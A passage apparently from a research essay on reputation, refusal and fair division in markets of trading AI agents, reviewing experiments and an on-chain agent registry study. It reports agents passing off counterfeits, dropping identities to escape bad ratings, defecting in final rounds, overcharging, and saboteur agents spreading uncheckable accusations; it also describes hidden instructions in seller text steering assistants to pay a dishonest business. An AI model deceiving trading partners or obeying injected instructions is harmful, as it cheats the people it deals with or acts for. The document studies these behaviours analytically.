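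In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents into arbitrarily named teams, let them share points for ten rounds, and then gave each agent a series of separate decisions. The main tests covered fifteen OpenAI models, from the small GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra, then the company's flagship. When agents divided ten points between an established teammate and one that had just joined, eleven of the fifteen models favoured the established teammate, typically giving it about 9 points and the newcomer 1.

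That isn't a clean test of the newcomer penalty either, because the newcomer had moved over from another team. But it resembles a buyer's choice between a known seller and an unknown one, where giving a point to one candidate takes it from the other. The models in CoopEval never had to compare two partners. Agents may be fairly trusting towards a stranger they meet alone and still pass that stranger over whenever a familiar partner is available.

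Chen also showed agents their former partners under new random handles, with team labels hidden. The preferences the agents had built up over ten rounds fell to about zero in fourteen of the fifteen models. This is unsurprising, since nothing linked the new handles to the old names, but it means a reset erases the whole record. How much a reset helps an agent then depends on how other agents treat unknown names.

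An agent about to drop its name is effectively playing its last round. In the final round against generous partners, de Melo and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice varied. Some models therefore seem much more likely than others to cheat just before dropping their names, even if their earlier records look the same.

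### Excusing a justified refusal

An agent that refuses to help cheats needs observers who won't think worse of it for refusing. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models as observers, all from mid-2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote 43,200 short examples in which one person helps another or refuses to. Each example stated the model's existing opinion of the recipient, and the model then judged the donor good or bad.

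The successful rules in the dictator-game model approve of fairness to good recipients, condemn unfairness to them, and approve of unfairness to bad recipients. If fairness is read as helping and unfairness as refusing to help, nearly every language model met the first two conditions, but most met the third only some of the time. These models approved of helping a bad recipient but were inconsistent about refusing one, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, a harsher rule.

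How lenient do observers need to be? Extending the earlier calculation for the dictator game of Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea. Take the version in which everyone plays FU and a fair split restores a bad name, but suppose observers excuse unfairness to a bad recipient only with probability e. With p again the chance of refusal and g the share of good names, losses and recoveries balance when

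0.01g² + g(1 − g)(1 − e) = (1 − p)(1 − g)(g + (1 − g)e).

With p at 0.5, the share of good names is 98% if observers always excuse such treatment, 96% if they excuse it three quarters of the time, 83% if half the time, and 33% if a quarter of the time. The share drops sharply once observers excuse less often than recipients refuse, because each bad name then spoils good names faster than it can recover. Observers that occasionally fail to excuse such treatment do almost no harm, but observers close to image scoring could ruin most players' reputations.

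Pires and colleagues simulated cooperation in a donation game where the benefit was five times the cost. When everyone shared the same opinions, the cooperation index was about 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing and 0.51 under image scoring. When each agent held private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's strict rule produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. The best observer for a central ratings service may therefore be a poor one for agents that each keep their own records.

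Instructions can make the observers harsher. When Pires and colleagues told models that their verdicts could affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models they tested moved towards image scoring. A marketplace that gave its rating model the same instruction could end up penalising buyers for avoiding cheats.

In most model families, later and larger versions were more lenient towards justified refusals, so current models may do better. The examples were also about people refusing to help someone, which looks worse than passing over a seller. But the verdicts shifted with the topic of the example and, less strongly, with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested.

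### Dividing a sum

When language models play the ultimatum game, they usually reject low offers, as people do. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies with this result and adds that the rejections depend on the model and the prompt, and can stop if the model is told only to maximise its payoff. A principal who wants the most from every purchase might give that instruction.

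These experiments tend to leave out the proposer's past behavior. For example, in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), the responder agent is told how many of 100 tokens the proposer has offered and must accept or reject the offer. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a model divides $10 on a person's behalf, and another person decides which offers to reject. Neither setup lets the responder avoid a proposer with a bad reputation before seeing an offer.

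Chen's experiment comes closest to a dictator game with visible records. In the main test, an agent had ten points, kept as many as it liked and divided the rest between two candidates. In one version, Chen wrote a history in which a teammate had always given the agent 0 to 2 points out of ten and a member of the other team had given it 8 to 10. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, by margins from 1.3 points for GPT-4o to 8.9 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The four smallest models favoured the stingy teammate. Chen repeated the test on three Claude models, and Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also favoured the outsider, by 4.8 and 4.0 points.

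This is direct reciprocity, since the candidates had treated the agent itself well or badly. In another test, closer to indirect reciprocity, agents learned that a teammate who had done nothing to them had been caught cheating. Agents on fourteen of the fifteen models cut the teammate's share to zero, but GPT-5.6 Terra gave a cheat 5.6 points instead of none when it shared its prize with the team.

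Agents were less forgiving when they were the victims. In a third test, two teammates singled out the agent and mistreated it over five rounds. Fifteen neutral rounds later, the stronger models still gave the culprits almost nothing, even when the culprits had apologised or returned the points. Since fairness in the dictator-game model depended heavily on redemption, agents this unforgiving could leave a market with many traders who can't recover their reputations.

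On fourteen of the fifteen models, 92% to 100% of the mistreated agents also gave up 3 of their 10 points to change teams when offered the chance. On thirteen models, no agent did so when nothing had gone wrong. Software agents can evidently give up points to escape bad partners, but these agents left after five bad rounds, which is different from refusing a stranger because of its record.

Equal treatment in these societies came mainly from imitation. Agents showed little favouritism on any model after a history in which everyone split points evenly, but most models favoured their own team after a history in which each team had done so. GPT-6 Astra split evenly between the candidates in 590 of 592 replies after ordinary play, but it favoured its own team by 5.6 points after Chen showed it a history of favouritism. Such agents might keep to an equal split while most others do, and drop it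 once they see enough unequal deals. Smaller models were also sensitive to wording. Putting the same task into plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini.

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to combine a sum to divide, visible records and a right to refuse a partner before any offer is made. RepuNet's investment game has all three elements, but it measures whether trustees keep their promises. Running the Tilburg dictator game with language-model agents would fill most of this gap, and letting dictators buy new names would fill the rest.

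Agents' results could differ from people's even if the average refusal rate were the same. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models with people playing a prisoner's dilemma on a network. Llama 4, a 2025 model, best matched the overall level of human cooperation, but its agents varied much less than people did. On a regular grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.07 for the agents and 0.17 for the people. If agents' minimum demands are that uniform, dictators won't face the uncertainty that helped make the human dictators in Tilburg generous.

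## Trials of markets in which AI agents trade

In the experiments described so far, agents made one or two moves and scored points from a table. Markets also have advertisements, hidden quality, rival sellers and haggling. Since late 2025, researchers have let language-model agents trade under such conditions. Most of these markets are simulations, but in one the agents sold their owners' real belongings.

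### A market where deception pays

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds in each run, with five runs per condition.

A high-quality product costs the seller $4, is worth $12 to the buyer and sells for $8. A low-quality product costs $2, is worth $4 and sells for $3. Sellers can advertise either product as the other. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's good and bad ratings, and learn the true quality after paying.

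| Product made | Product advertised | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality | High quality | $6 | −$4 |
| High quality | Low quality | −$1 | $9 |

A seller can spend $18 per round on production. It can make four good products and earn $16 honestly, or pass off nine poor ones as good and earn $54.

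The platform fixes each price halfway between the product's cost and its value, so every honest sale splits the gain equally. A seller can cheat but can't demand more than half the gain from an honest sale. The experiment therefore tests honesty but not bargaining over the split.

### What sellers said and what they did

In every round, the researchers asked each seller five questions that it would not remember afterwards. Each question described a weakness of the reputation system and offered a choice between exploiting it and behaving well.

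| Weakness | Answers that chose to exploit it |
|---|---|
| Cheating in the final round | 100% |
| Returning under a new identity | 63.4% |
| Cheating at the start, before buyers have any record to go on | 43.4% |
| Buying a good reputation with low prices | 23.2% |
| Cheating before bad ratings become visible | 16.2% |

The wording probably raised some of these figures. In the question about new identities, the seller was told that its many bad reviews from past fraud made it extremely hard to attract buyers, and that it could clear them all by re-entering the market. The 63.4% therefore measures how often GPT-4o takes a reset when offered one, which may be much more often than it would think of one unprompted.

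Sellers also reset their identities during trading, on average 10.6 times per run, or in about a tenth of their turns. Here too, the instructions listed re-entry as an available action.

These resets gained the sellers nothing, because buyers had plenty of money and bought every item on sale, whatever the seller's record. Lei and colleagues point out that a seller who cared only about profit should therefore have cheated every time. Yet only 13% to 26% of items were counterfeits (poor products advertised as good), depending on the set of runs. The sellers may have held back because their instructions said that better ratings might attract more buyers.

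The buyers' willingness to buy was reasonable on average. In the runs with 13% counterfeits, about 17% of the products advertised as high quality were fakes. A buyer gains $4 from a genuine one and loses $4 on a fake, so its expected gain was about $2.60 per purchase. Refusing made sense only against a seller who cheated more than half the time. The experiment therefore shows how sellers behave when they fear for their reputation but nobody refuses them.

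### Adding a stake

In a second version, sellers could attach a stake to any listing. The stake was $8 for a product advertised as high quality. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If buyers challenge with probability p, a seller who posts a stake and cheats earns 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when p exceeds a quarter.

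| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyer gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' share of the total gain | 61% | 52% |

The last row follows from the first two. Honest sales split the gain equally here because the researchers set the prices that way. Only cheating could therefore move the sellers' share away from half, and less cheating brought it closer to half.

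The reported figures also suggest that no seller ever lost a stake. With stakes available, sellers sold 364.6 genuine high-quality products, 83.0 honestly described poor ones and 14.0 counterfeits per run. If each counterfeit earned its full $6, total profit would be 364.6 × 4 + 83.0 × 1 + 14.0 × 6 = $1,625.40, exactly the reported figure. Unless the reported profit leaves out penalties, sellers either sold counterfeits without a stake, as the rules allowed, or sold them to buyers who didn't challenge.

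GPT-4o sellers apparently became more honest because the rules described a penalty, without anyone having to impose it. A more calculating seller could have skipped the stake and kept the $6. Lei and colleagues show that such cheats would find no customers if buyers refused every high-quality claim without a stake behind it. The scheme therefore still depends on buyers refusing, but they only have to check whether a listing has a stake, and a seller can't change that by taking a new name.

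Lei and colleagues also tested both versions under financial pressure by posting messages to sellers about higher platform fees, a price war or an overdue loan. With ratings only, counterfeits fell from the earlier 45.8 per run to between 7 and 10, perhaps because sellers could talk to each other in these runs. Adding stakes cut the number to 0 under the fee message and 1 under the loan message, but only from 9.8 to 8 under the price war message. The benefit of stakes therefore depends a good deal on how much cheating there would be without them.

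### Buyers who could leave and didn't

Customers in another simulated market had a reason to refuse sellers and an alternative to trading with them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 for four sellers and four customers in a market much like car repair. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the seller can tell which. A small repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while a big repair costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

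Sellers set their own price for each repair. In the basic version, they can do a small repair on a big problem, or do a small repair and charge for a big one. Sellers given no goal, or instructed to maximise their own payoff, intended to do both whenever they could.

When the agents met only once, customers avoided self-interested sellers altogether. Over 16 rounds, prices fell, and nearly all customers were buying by the fourth round. But the self-interested sellers still did small repairs on big problems almost every time.

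At that point, customers should have left the market, because they could expect to gain about 1 by buying and 1.6 by staying out. A small repair works half the time, so it is worth 5 on average, and customers paid these sellers about 4. Erlei and Meub conclude that customers looked mainly at whether prices were low and gave little thought to the sellers' incentives.

In half of the markets, customers could recognise sellers from one round to the next, so they could have avoided anyone who had cheated them. Self-interested sellers cheated as much in these markets as in the others. Sellers with no stated goal cheated a little less, leaving 87% of big problems unsolved instead of nearly 100%. People who played the same game in an earlier experiment left 73% unsolved when customers could not recognise sellers and 64% when they could.

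Customers' earnings changed much more, but in opposite directions. Customers of self-interested sellers earned $55 per market when they could recognise sellers and $160 when they couldn't. Customers of sellers without a stated goal earned $184 and $103 respectively. Erlei and Meub take this as evidence that reputation has unpredictable effects on agents, but luck may explain much of the change. The self-interested sellers charged almost the same average price in both versions, 4.1 and 3.9, and always did the small repair. The reported payoffs imply that about 48% of their customers' purchases solved the problem when sellers were recognisable and 69% when they weren't, so customers in the second version seem to have drawn more small problems.

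The customers' failure to leave is better established, but it is weak evidence about public ratings because each customer knew only its own experience. Customers also had little to gain from avoiding one cheating seller when the other three cheated too.

Agents may respond better to a reputation that is stated outright. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), agents haggled over products such as cameras, and in some negotiations the seller had a damaged reputation, for example because of a scandal. When only one product was on offer, the damaged reputation lowered the share of negotiations that ended in a deal for all five models tested, from 79% to 68% on average. The effect was inconsistent when several products were on offer.

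The extra refusals did not obviously help the buyers. Buyers' scores, which combined savings with how well the product matched what they wanted, also fell for all five models in the single-product negotiations. The models were old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. A negotiation can also fail because either side walks away.

### Cutting off cheats or preventing the cheating

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared refusal with other remedies. Their market had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3, each told to care only about its own total. Each agent could produce one of three goods. It lost 1 for every unit it produced and gained 3 for every unit it consumed of the other two goods, so if two agents swapped one unit each, both gained 2 overall. An agent could also take its partner's goods and deliver nothing.

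The market ran for 200 rounds. The researchers raised the number of programmed cheats to 4 in round 51, 8 in round 101 and 16 in round 151. Agents could send messages in every version, and all but one version added another arrangement.

| Arrangement | Average honest agent's total gain | Compared with messages only |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator carries out trades | 1,556 | +29% |
| Agents cut links to cheats and seek new partners | 1,352 | +12% |
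| A regulator warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 | +7% |
| Messages only | 1,209 | |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 | −7% |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | −9% |
| Agents file complaints for a fee | 852 | −30% |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 | −43% |

Each row is a single run, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Agents in every version also remembered how their partners had behaved and could reject any trade, so the comparison shows only what public scores and cut links add when agents can already refuse trades.

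Public scores alone ranked below messages only, but scores combined with the power to cut links ranked above. One weakness of the scores was that every agent started with a perfect 1, and each new trade counted for only 10% of the updated score. A newly arrived cheat therefore looked as good as an agent with a spotless record, and had to cheat seven times in a row before its score fell below 0.5. When agents can easily take new names, a market needs to penalize newcomers, and these scores did the opposite. This can't fully explain the poor result, because the version with scores was already behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived.

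The market did far worse with paid punishment than with messages only. This suggests that agents did punish and that the punishments destroyed value, since each unit spent took three from the target. Ng and Shen instead blame the poor result on agents who left the punishing to others, but if nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as with messages only.

The contracts resembled stakes, since any agent that broke one paid the victim 6. They worked much less well than the stakes in TruthMarketTwin. Signing took several steps, and agents often declined. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages only. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due. A stake that a seller posts once with a listing avoids most of this negotiation.

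The mediator did best because neither party could cheat once both had handed a trade over to it. It also makes identities matter less, since a cheat with a new identity still has to deliver. However, the mediator doesn't check whether the terms are fair. Its "execute_fair" action carries out whatever exchange the proposer asked for, so a trade of one unit for five would go through as reliably as an even swap.

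The researchers then replaced the programmed cheats with language-model saboteurs. The saboteurs' most effective messages mentioned real trades and added accusations about motives that nobody could check. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Honest agents could use the public record to dismiss false claims about past trades, but not to find out whether a partner secretly saved its best offers for somebody else. Complaints about unfair division are often just as hard to check.

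### Choosing among offers

If buyers compare several offers, competition can limit a seller's share even when nobody knows the seller's reputation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents make such comparisons. Assistant agents looked for the restaurant or contractor that met a customer's needs at the lowest price, and agents for the businesses answered questions and sent proposals.

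All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market, and they rarely chose the third. If the proposals were equally good, the customer lost nothing, but an assistant that pays before the other offers arrive can't check whether they are. A fast seller who expects this behaviour can raise its price without losing the sale. The equal split in the earlier bargaining models depended on what a buyer could expect from the next partner, and that expectation has no effect on an assistant that never considers another partner.

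When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found.

Bansal and colleagues also let a business put false or manipulative text in its description, such as invented awards and reviews, warnings about its rivals, or hidden instructions to the assistant. This text had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It affected GPT-4o and two small open models much more, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. An agent could in principle have ignored the invented reviews, since they were part of the seller's own text, but the market had no independent record to check instead. It also had no repeat dealings, so a cheated customer could not refuse the business next time.

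### Who gets the gain

Some studies measured honesty, while others measured the total gain from trade or how it was divided. Only one, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), let owners keep what their agents bought. It describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack without asking their owners for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

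| Study | Honesty | Total gain | Division of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Counterfeits | Both sides | Equal by design unless sellers cheat |
| Erlei and Meub | Bad repairs and overcharging | Both sides | Each side's earnings, with free prices |
| Ng and Shen | Failure to deliver | Honest agents | Only inequality between agents' totals |
| Bansal and colleagues | Response to planted falsehoods | Customers only | Not measured |
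| Oh and colleagues | Not scored separately | Share of negotiations that end in a deal | Buyer's share, as part of a wider score |
| Anthropic | Not measured | Number and value of deals | Price gaps between models |

In one condition, Erlei and Meub told sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer. Over 16 rounds of the basic version, these sellers were mostly honest and rarely overcharged or left a problem unsolved, but this didn't produce an equal split when customers couldn't recognise them. Competition for customers pushed prices down to about 4.4 per repair, far below the average of about 7 that an equal split would have needed. Sellers then earned about nothing on average, while customers earned 5.6 per round.

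People playing the same game divided the earnings the opposite way. When customers could recognise sellers, people cheated less, but sellers' average earnings rose from 2.4 to 2.7 per round and customers' fell from 1.2 to 0.9.

In Project Deal, the division depended on which model did the bargaining. The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants didn't know about the difference in models. The goods that actually changed hands were those traded in one of the all-Opus runs.

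For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

Anthropic doesn't report how these gaps compare with the gain in each deal, but a hypothetical sale shows how much they could matter. Suppose a seller would accept $15 for a lamp, a buyer would pay up to $25, and two Opus agents would agree on $20, splitting the $10 gain equally. If only the buyer used Haiku, the average gap would raise the price to $22.45 and give the seller about 75% of the gain. If only the seller used Haiku, the price would fall to $17.32 and the seller would get about 23%.

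These estimates come from deals the agents chose to make, so part of the gap may reflect Opus agents finding better opportunities. Opening prices can also shift the division. Oh and colleagues found that increasing a camera's initial price from $520 to $550 raised the average final price by $5 to $15 across three Gemini models.

### Unfairness that nobody notices

Owners of Haiku agents got worse deals, but they didn't report feeling worse treated. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They answered after seeing the outcomes of all four runs.

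This is a serious problem for any system that relies on refusal. Agents get bad records from complaints, and people complain only about what they notice. If a stronger selling agent takes three quarters of the gain and the buyer's owner considers the deal fair, the seller gets a good rating. The next buyer then has no reason to refuse the seller, and the seller has no need to change its name.

The dictator-game model with refusal gives a rough idea of how much unfairness has to be noticed. An unfair player with a good name earned 1.5 per round there, while one with a bad name earned 1 − p, where p is the chance that recipients refuse it. A fair player earned 1. If the unfair player has a good name for a share f of the time, unfairness pays when

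1.5f + (1 − p)(1 − f) > 1, or f > p/(p + 0.5).

When recipients refuse low-reputation players half the time, a player gains by being unfair if it keeps a good reputation more than half the time. Even refusing them every time doesn't deter unfairness that mostly goes unnoticed, because a player still gains if it keeps a good reputation more than two thirds of the time.

Project Deal doesn't prove that owners would miss such gaps in an ordinary market. The participants were colleagues and volunteers, the sums were small, and three of the four runs had no real consequences. The average fairness ratings could also hide some dissatisfaction, because the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, so opposite complaints would cancel out. The market also had no reputation ratings or repeat dealings that might have revealed a pattern. A firm that lost 20% on every purchase for a year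 would have more reason to investigate.

Someone with access to many deals could also notice what individual owners miss. Anthropic found the gap by comparing prices for the same items across runs, and a marketplace could publish similar comparisons. It would need enough sales of similar goods, which is easier with tables of shipping prices than with used bikes. Even then, it would need to know the seller's costs to judge whether a price splits the gain equally.

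Even if owners learned about the gap, refusal might be the wrong response. The Opus agents hadn't broken a promise, and a Haiku owner who avoided them all would give up deals that still left both sides better off. The owner would probably do better to get a stronger agent, or to buy where sellers post the same price for everyone. Posted prices remove the advantage of bargaining skill, although a seller without competitors could still set a high price.

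## Measurements of an open registry of AI agents

Ratings in the simulated markets came from agents that had just traded, but in an open registry, anyone who can pay a small network fee can rate any agent except their own, even one they have never dealt with. Xiong and colleagues studied how this worked in ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard, on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BNB) and Base blockchains. They collected every registration and rating from the launches in January and February 2026 to 13 May, along with the files these entries link to, the fees users paid, and x402 payments to registered agents.

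| | Ethereum | BNB | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

### Registrations without a service

Of 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 listed a service for buyers to contact. Fewer may be reachable, because a listed service doesn't necessarily answer. In October 2026 ASPERN, a company that tracks agent registries and agent-run funds, reported that 683 of the 2,579 agent hosts it had probed replied.

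Much of the registration was automated. On Ethereum, users created 48% of the agents in batches of up to 182, and 53% of the agents never had a link to a description file. Most description files on BNB were valid, but around half of its agents had the same one-line description of a trading agent. Some mass registration has an innocent explanation, since platforms register agents for their users. For example, Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

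An agent could have ratings without offering a service. At the end of the study, 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a description file, so buyers could not reach them through the registry.

### Four conditions for a usable score

The registry offers a function that averages whichever ratings the caller selects. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that such an average must meet before a buyer can rely on it:

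- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few hostile ratings can't move the average as far as their author likes.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction.
- Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They found that the registry met none of them.

The scales differ because the standard lets reviewers choose both the number and the label. Reviewers used the field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollars of revenue. Scales seem to be mixed even under a single label. For "review" on Ethereum, the middle half of the values ran from 4 to 86, which suggests that some reviewers marked out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent with scores of 5 out of 5 and 100 out of 100 would average 52.5, below an agent with two scores of 60 out of 100.

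An older draft of Ethereum's standard limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required an agent's signed permission before a client could rate it. Both rules were deliberately dropped late in the standard's development, and the live registries have neither. Requiring permission would not have stopped owners from approving their own fake clients, but it would have kept out rivals, who can now rate any agent.

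### How one rating moves an average

If the 340 ratings of the seller of shipping prices average 90 out of 100, they add up to 30,600. If a rival then posts one rating of −30,600, the total and the average both fall to 0. In general, one rating of (n + 1)t − nm moves an average of m over n ratings to a target t. The registry accepts any number up to 10^38 in size, positive or negative, so no realistic number of honest ratings protects an agent.

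Such crude attacks don't seem to have been common. Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100 on Base, but 730 of them were revenue figures, and only 20 values were negative. A careful buyer could also ignore values outside the expected range.

Ignoring extreme values makes manipulation slower but not much more expensive. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one rating of 100 to raise its average to 90, because (170 + 100)/3 = 90. An agent with 340 ratings that average 85 would need 170 ratings of 100, which would cost 46 cents in total at the median fee on Base. For labels that appeared to use a 100-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one extra top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

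Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or a trimmed mean, which would keep a single extreme rating from skewing the score. But an operator with hundreds of wallets could still control the median of 340 honest ratings by adding about 340 fake ones, which would cost less than a dollar in total on Base.

### Ratings without dealings, at a fraction of a cent

A reviewer can attach a file with proof of payment or a reference to the task, but 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base, and all ratings on BNB had neither.

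Reviewers may have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each reviewer's wallet on Base had sent any payment of the type x402 uses. Only 6.2% of the wallets had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. This test is lenient because a payment to anyone counts, but it misses reviewers who tried a free service or paid from a different wallet.

The median fee for posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB and $0.0027 on Base. Since the median agent needs only one rating to reach 90, these are also the median costs of reaching it. On Base, agents with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the median rating fee, and a mean of $16.74.

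Past receipts only roughly indicate what a manipulator could gain, because they leave out payments through shared wallets and escrow accounts, and a better score might not bring in new business. But even a small gain can pay for manipulation. One extra six-cent sale of stale prices, won through a better score, would pay for 22 ratings on Base. It would barely pay for one on Ethereum, where high fees give some protection.

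### Reviewers with the same first funder

An owner can get around the ban on self-rating by using a new wallet, but someone usually has to send that wallet a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues therefore traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet. They flagged any group of two or more reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, directly or through other reviewers. They also linked wallets across blockchains.

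| | Ethereum | BNB | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB and Base, removing the flagged ratings therefore leaves most rated agents with no score at all.

Some agents still had other ratings after the flagged ones were removed, so their scores could be compared with and without the flagged ratings. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points. For agents that listed a service, the increase was 15.9 points, and 81% of the rated agents in this group had flagged ratings. This looks like deliberate promotion of agents that customers might hire.

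On BNB the flagged ratings had lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, but probably not because rivals were attacking each other. Twenty reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, almost three quarters of the total on that blockchain. Their ratings look automated, since 73% of them gave a score of exactly 70, most often under the label "personality".

On Base, Xiong and colleagues traced 80 wallets to one operator. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The operator had funded the wallets through a smart contract. The main test ignores funders of that type, so it can also miss fake reviewers.

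Individual entries can look just as mechanical. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page from a public registry explorer, shows an Ethereum agent rated 100 for privacy. The stated reason, that audited implementations of the standard increase confidence in deployments, has nothing to do with the agent. Quicknode also records that an agent on Base received the same score for the same reason a day earlier.

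### Innocent reviewers who share a funder

Real reviewers can also share a funder. Many people get their first cryptocurrency by withdrawing it from an exchange, and large exchanges send withdrawals from a few wallets. If a hundred strangers withdrew from the same exchange wallet and each posted one honest rating, the test would flag all hundred. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, the test excludes smart contracts but not exchanges' ordinary wallets. A platform that pays its users' first fees would create the same pattern.

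The ratings with payment proofs give some reason to take this seriously. On Base, 713 of the 770 ratings with a declared proof came from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof is no evidence of a genuine review, because nobody checks it. But 669 of the 770 proofs contain a reference to a real payment, nearly always into the escrow account of a single marketplace, so at least 612 flagged ratings cite a payment that took place. The funding data fit two explanations. An operator may have paid its own agents through the escrow or copied references from other people's payments, or the reviewers may have been ordinary customers of one marketplace whose wallets had a common funder.

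The 90.6% figure for Base is therefore the share of reviewers whose money can be linked, not the share who are fakes. Even without the flags, there is a case against treating these ratings as independent opinions. On BNB, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) studied the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum up to 9 April and found that one address had written 65.8% of the ratings. Its data came from *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), which contains 980 ratings, so that address wrote about 645.

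A reviewer this active could be an honest monitoring service that checks whether agents respond and posts the results. Such ratings might be accurate, but they wouldn't help a buyer avoid a seller that responds promptly with outdated prices.

### Leaving the scoring to outside services

Supporters of the standard can reply that nobody should use the raw average, since Ethereum's text leaves filtering reviewers to outside services. The live averaging function also requires the caller to supply a list of reviewers. On this view, Xiong and colleagues tested a score that the standard's designers had already advised against.

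The reply is reasonable for scales and extreme values, because an outside service can discard strange numbers and use a median. It is weaker on the other two conditions, because a service that starts from the same ratings can't recover evidence that reviewers never supplied or score an agent that has no credible ratings left. Xiong and colleagues add that the expected services for judging reviewers didn't yet exist. Some services may do better by using other evidence. For instance, *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers from payment histories instead of reviews.

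A contributor to Ethereum's discussion thread made a similar argument about stakes, saying that a bond adds little security without a way to settle disputes and that a single compulsory design would suit few of the possible uses. Developers have since proposed their own additions. One wrote in the same thread that an agent can invent clients and review itself, and suggested a system in which agents lock up money and lose it if they fail to deliver.

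Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the standard's proposers and recommended several changes, which they haven't tested. Each label would have a fixed unit and range, ratings would need evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent, and influence would cost more as the value at stake rose. The changes would also cap the combined influence of reviewers with a common funder. That cap would limit a reviewer farm, but it would also leave the hundred strangers funded through the same exchange with about as much combined influence as one reviewer.

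The standard had not adopted the central change by October. *SoK* (2026), a survey of infrastructure for agents, still lists ERC-8004 as a draft in which evidence of completed work is optional. Most of the new proposals concern neighbouring problems:

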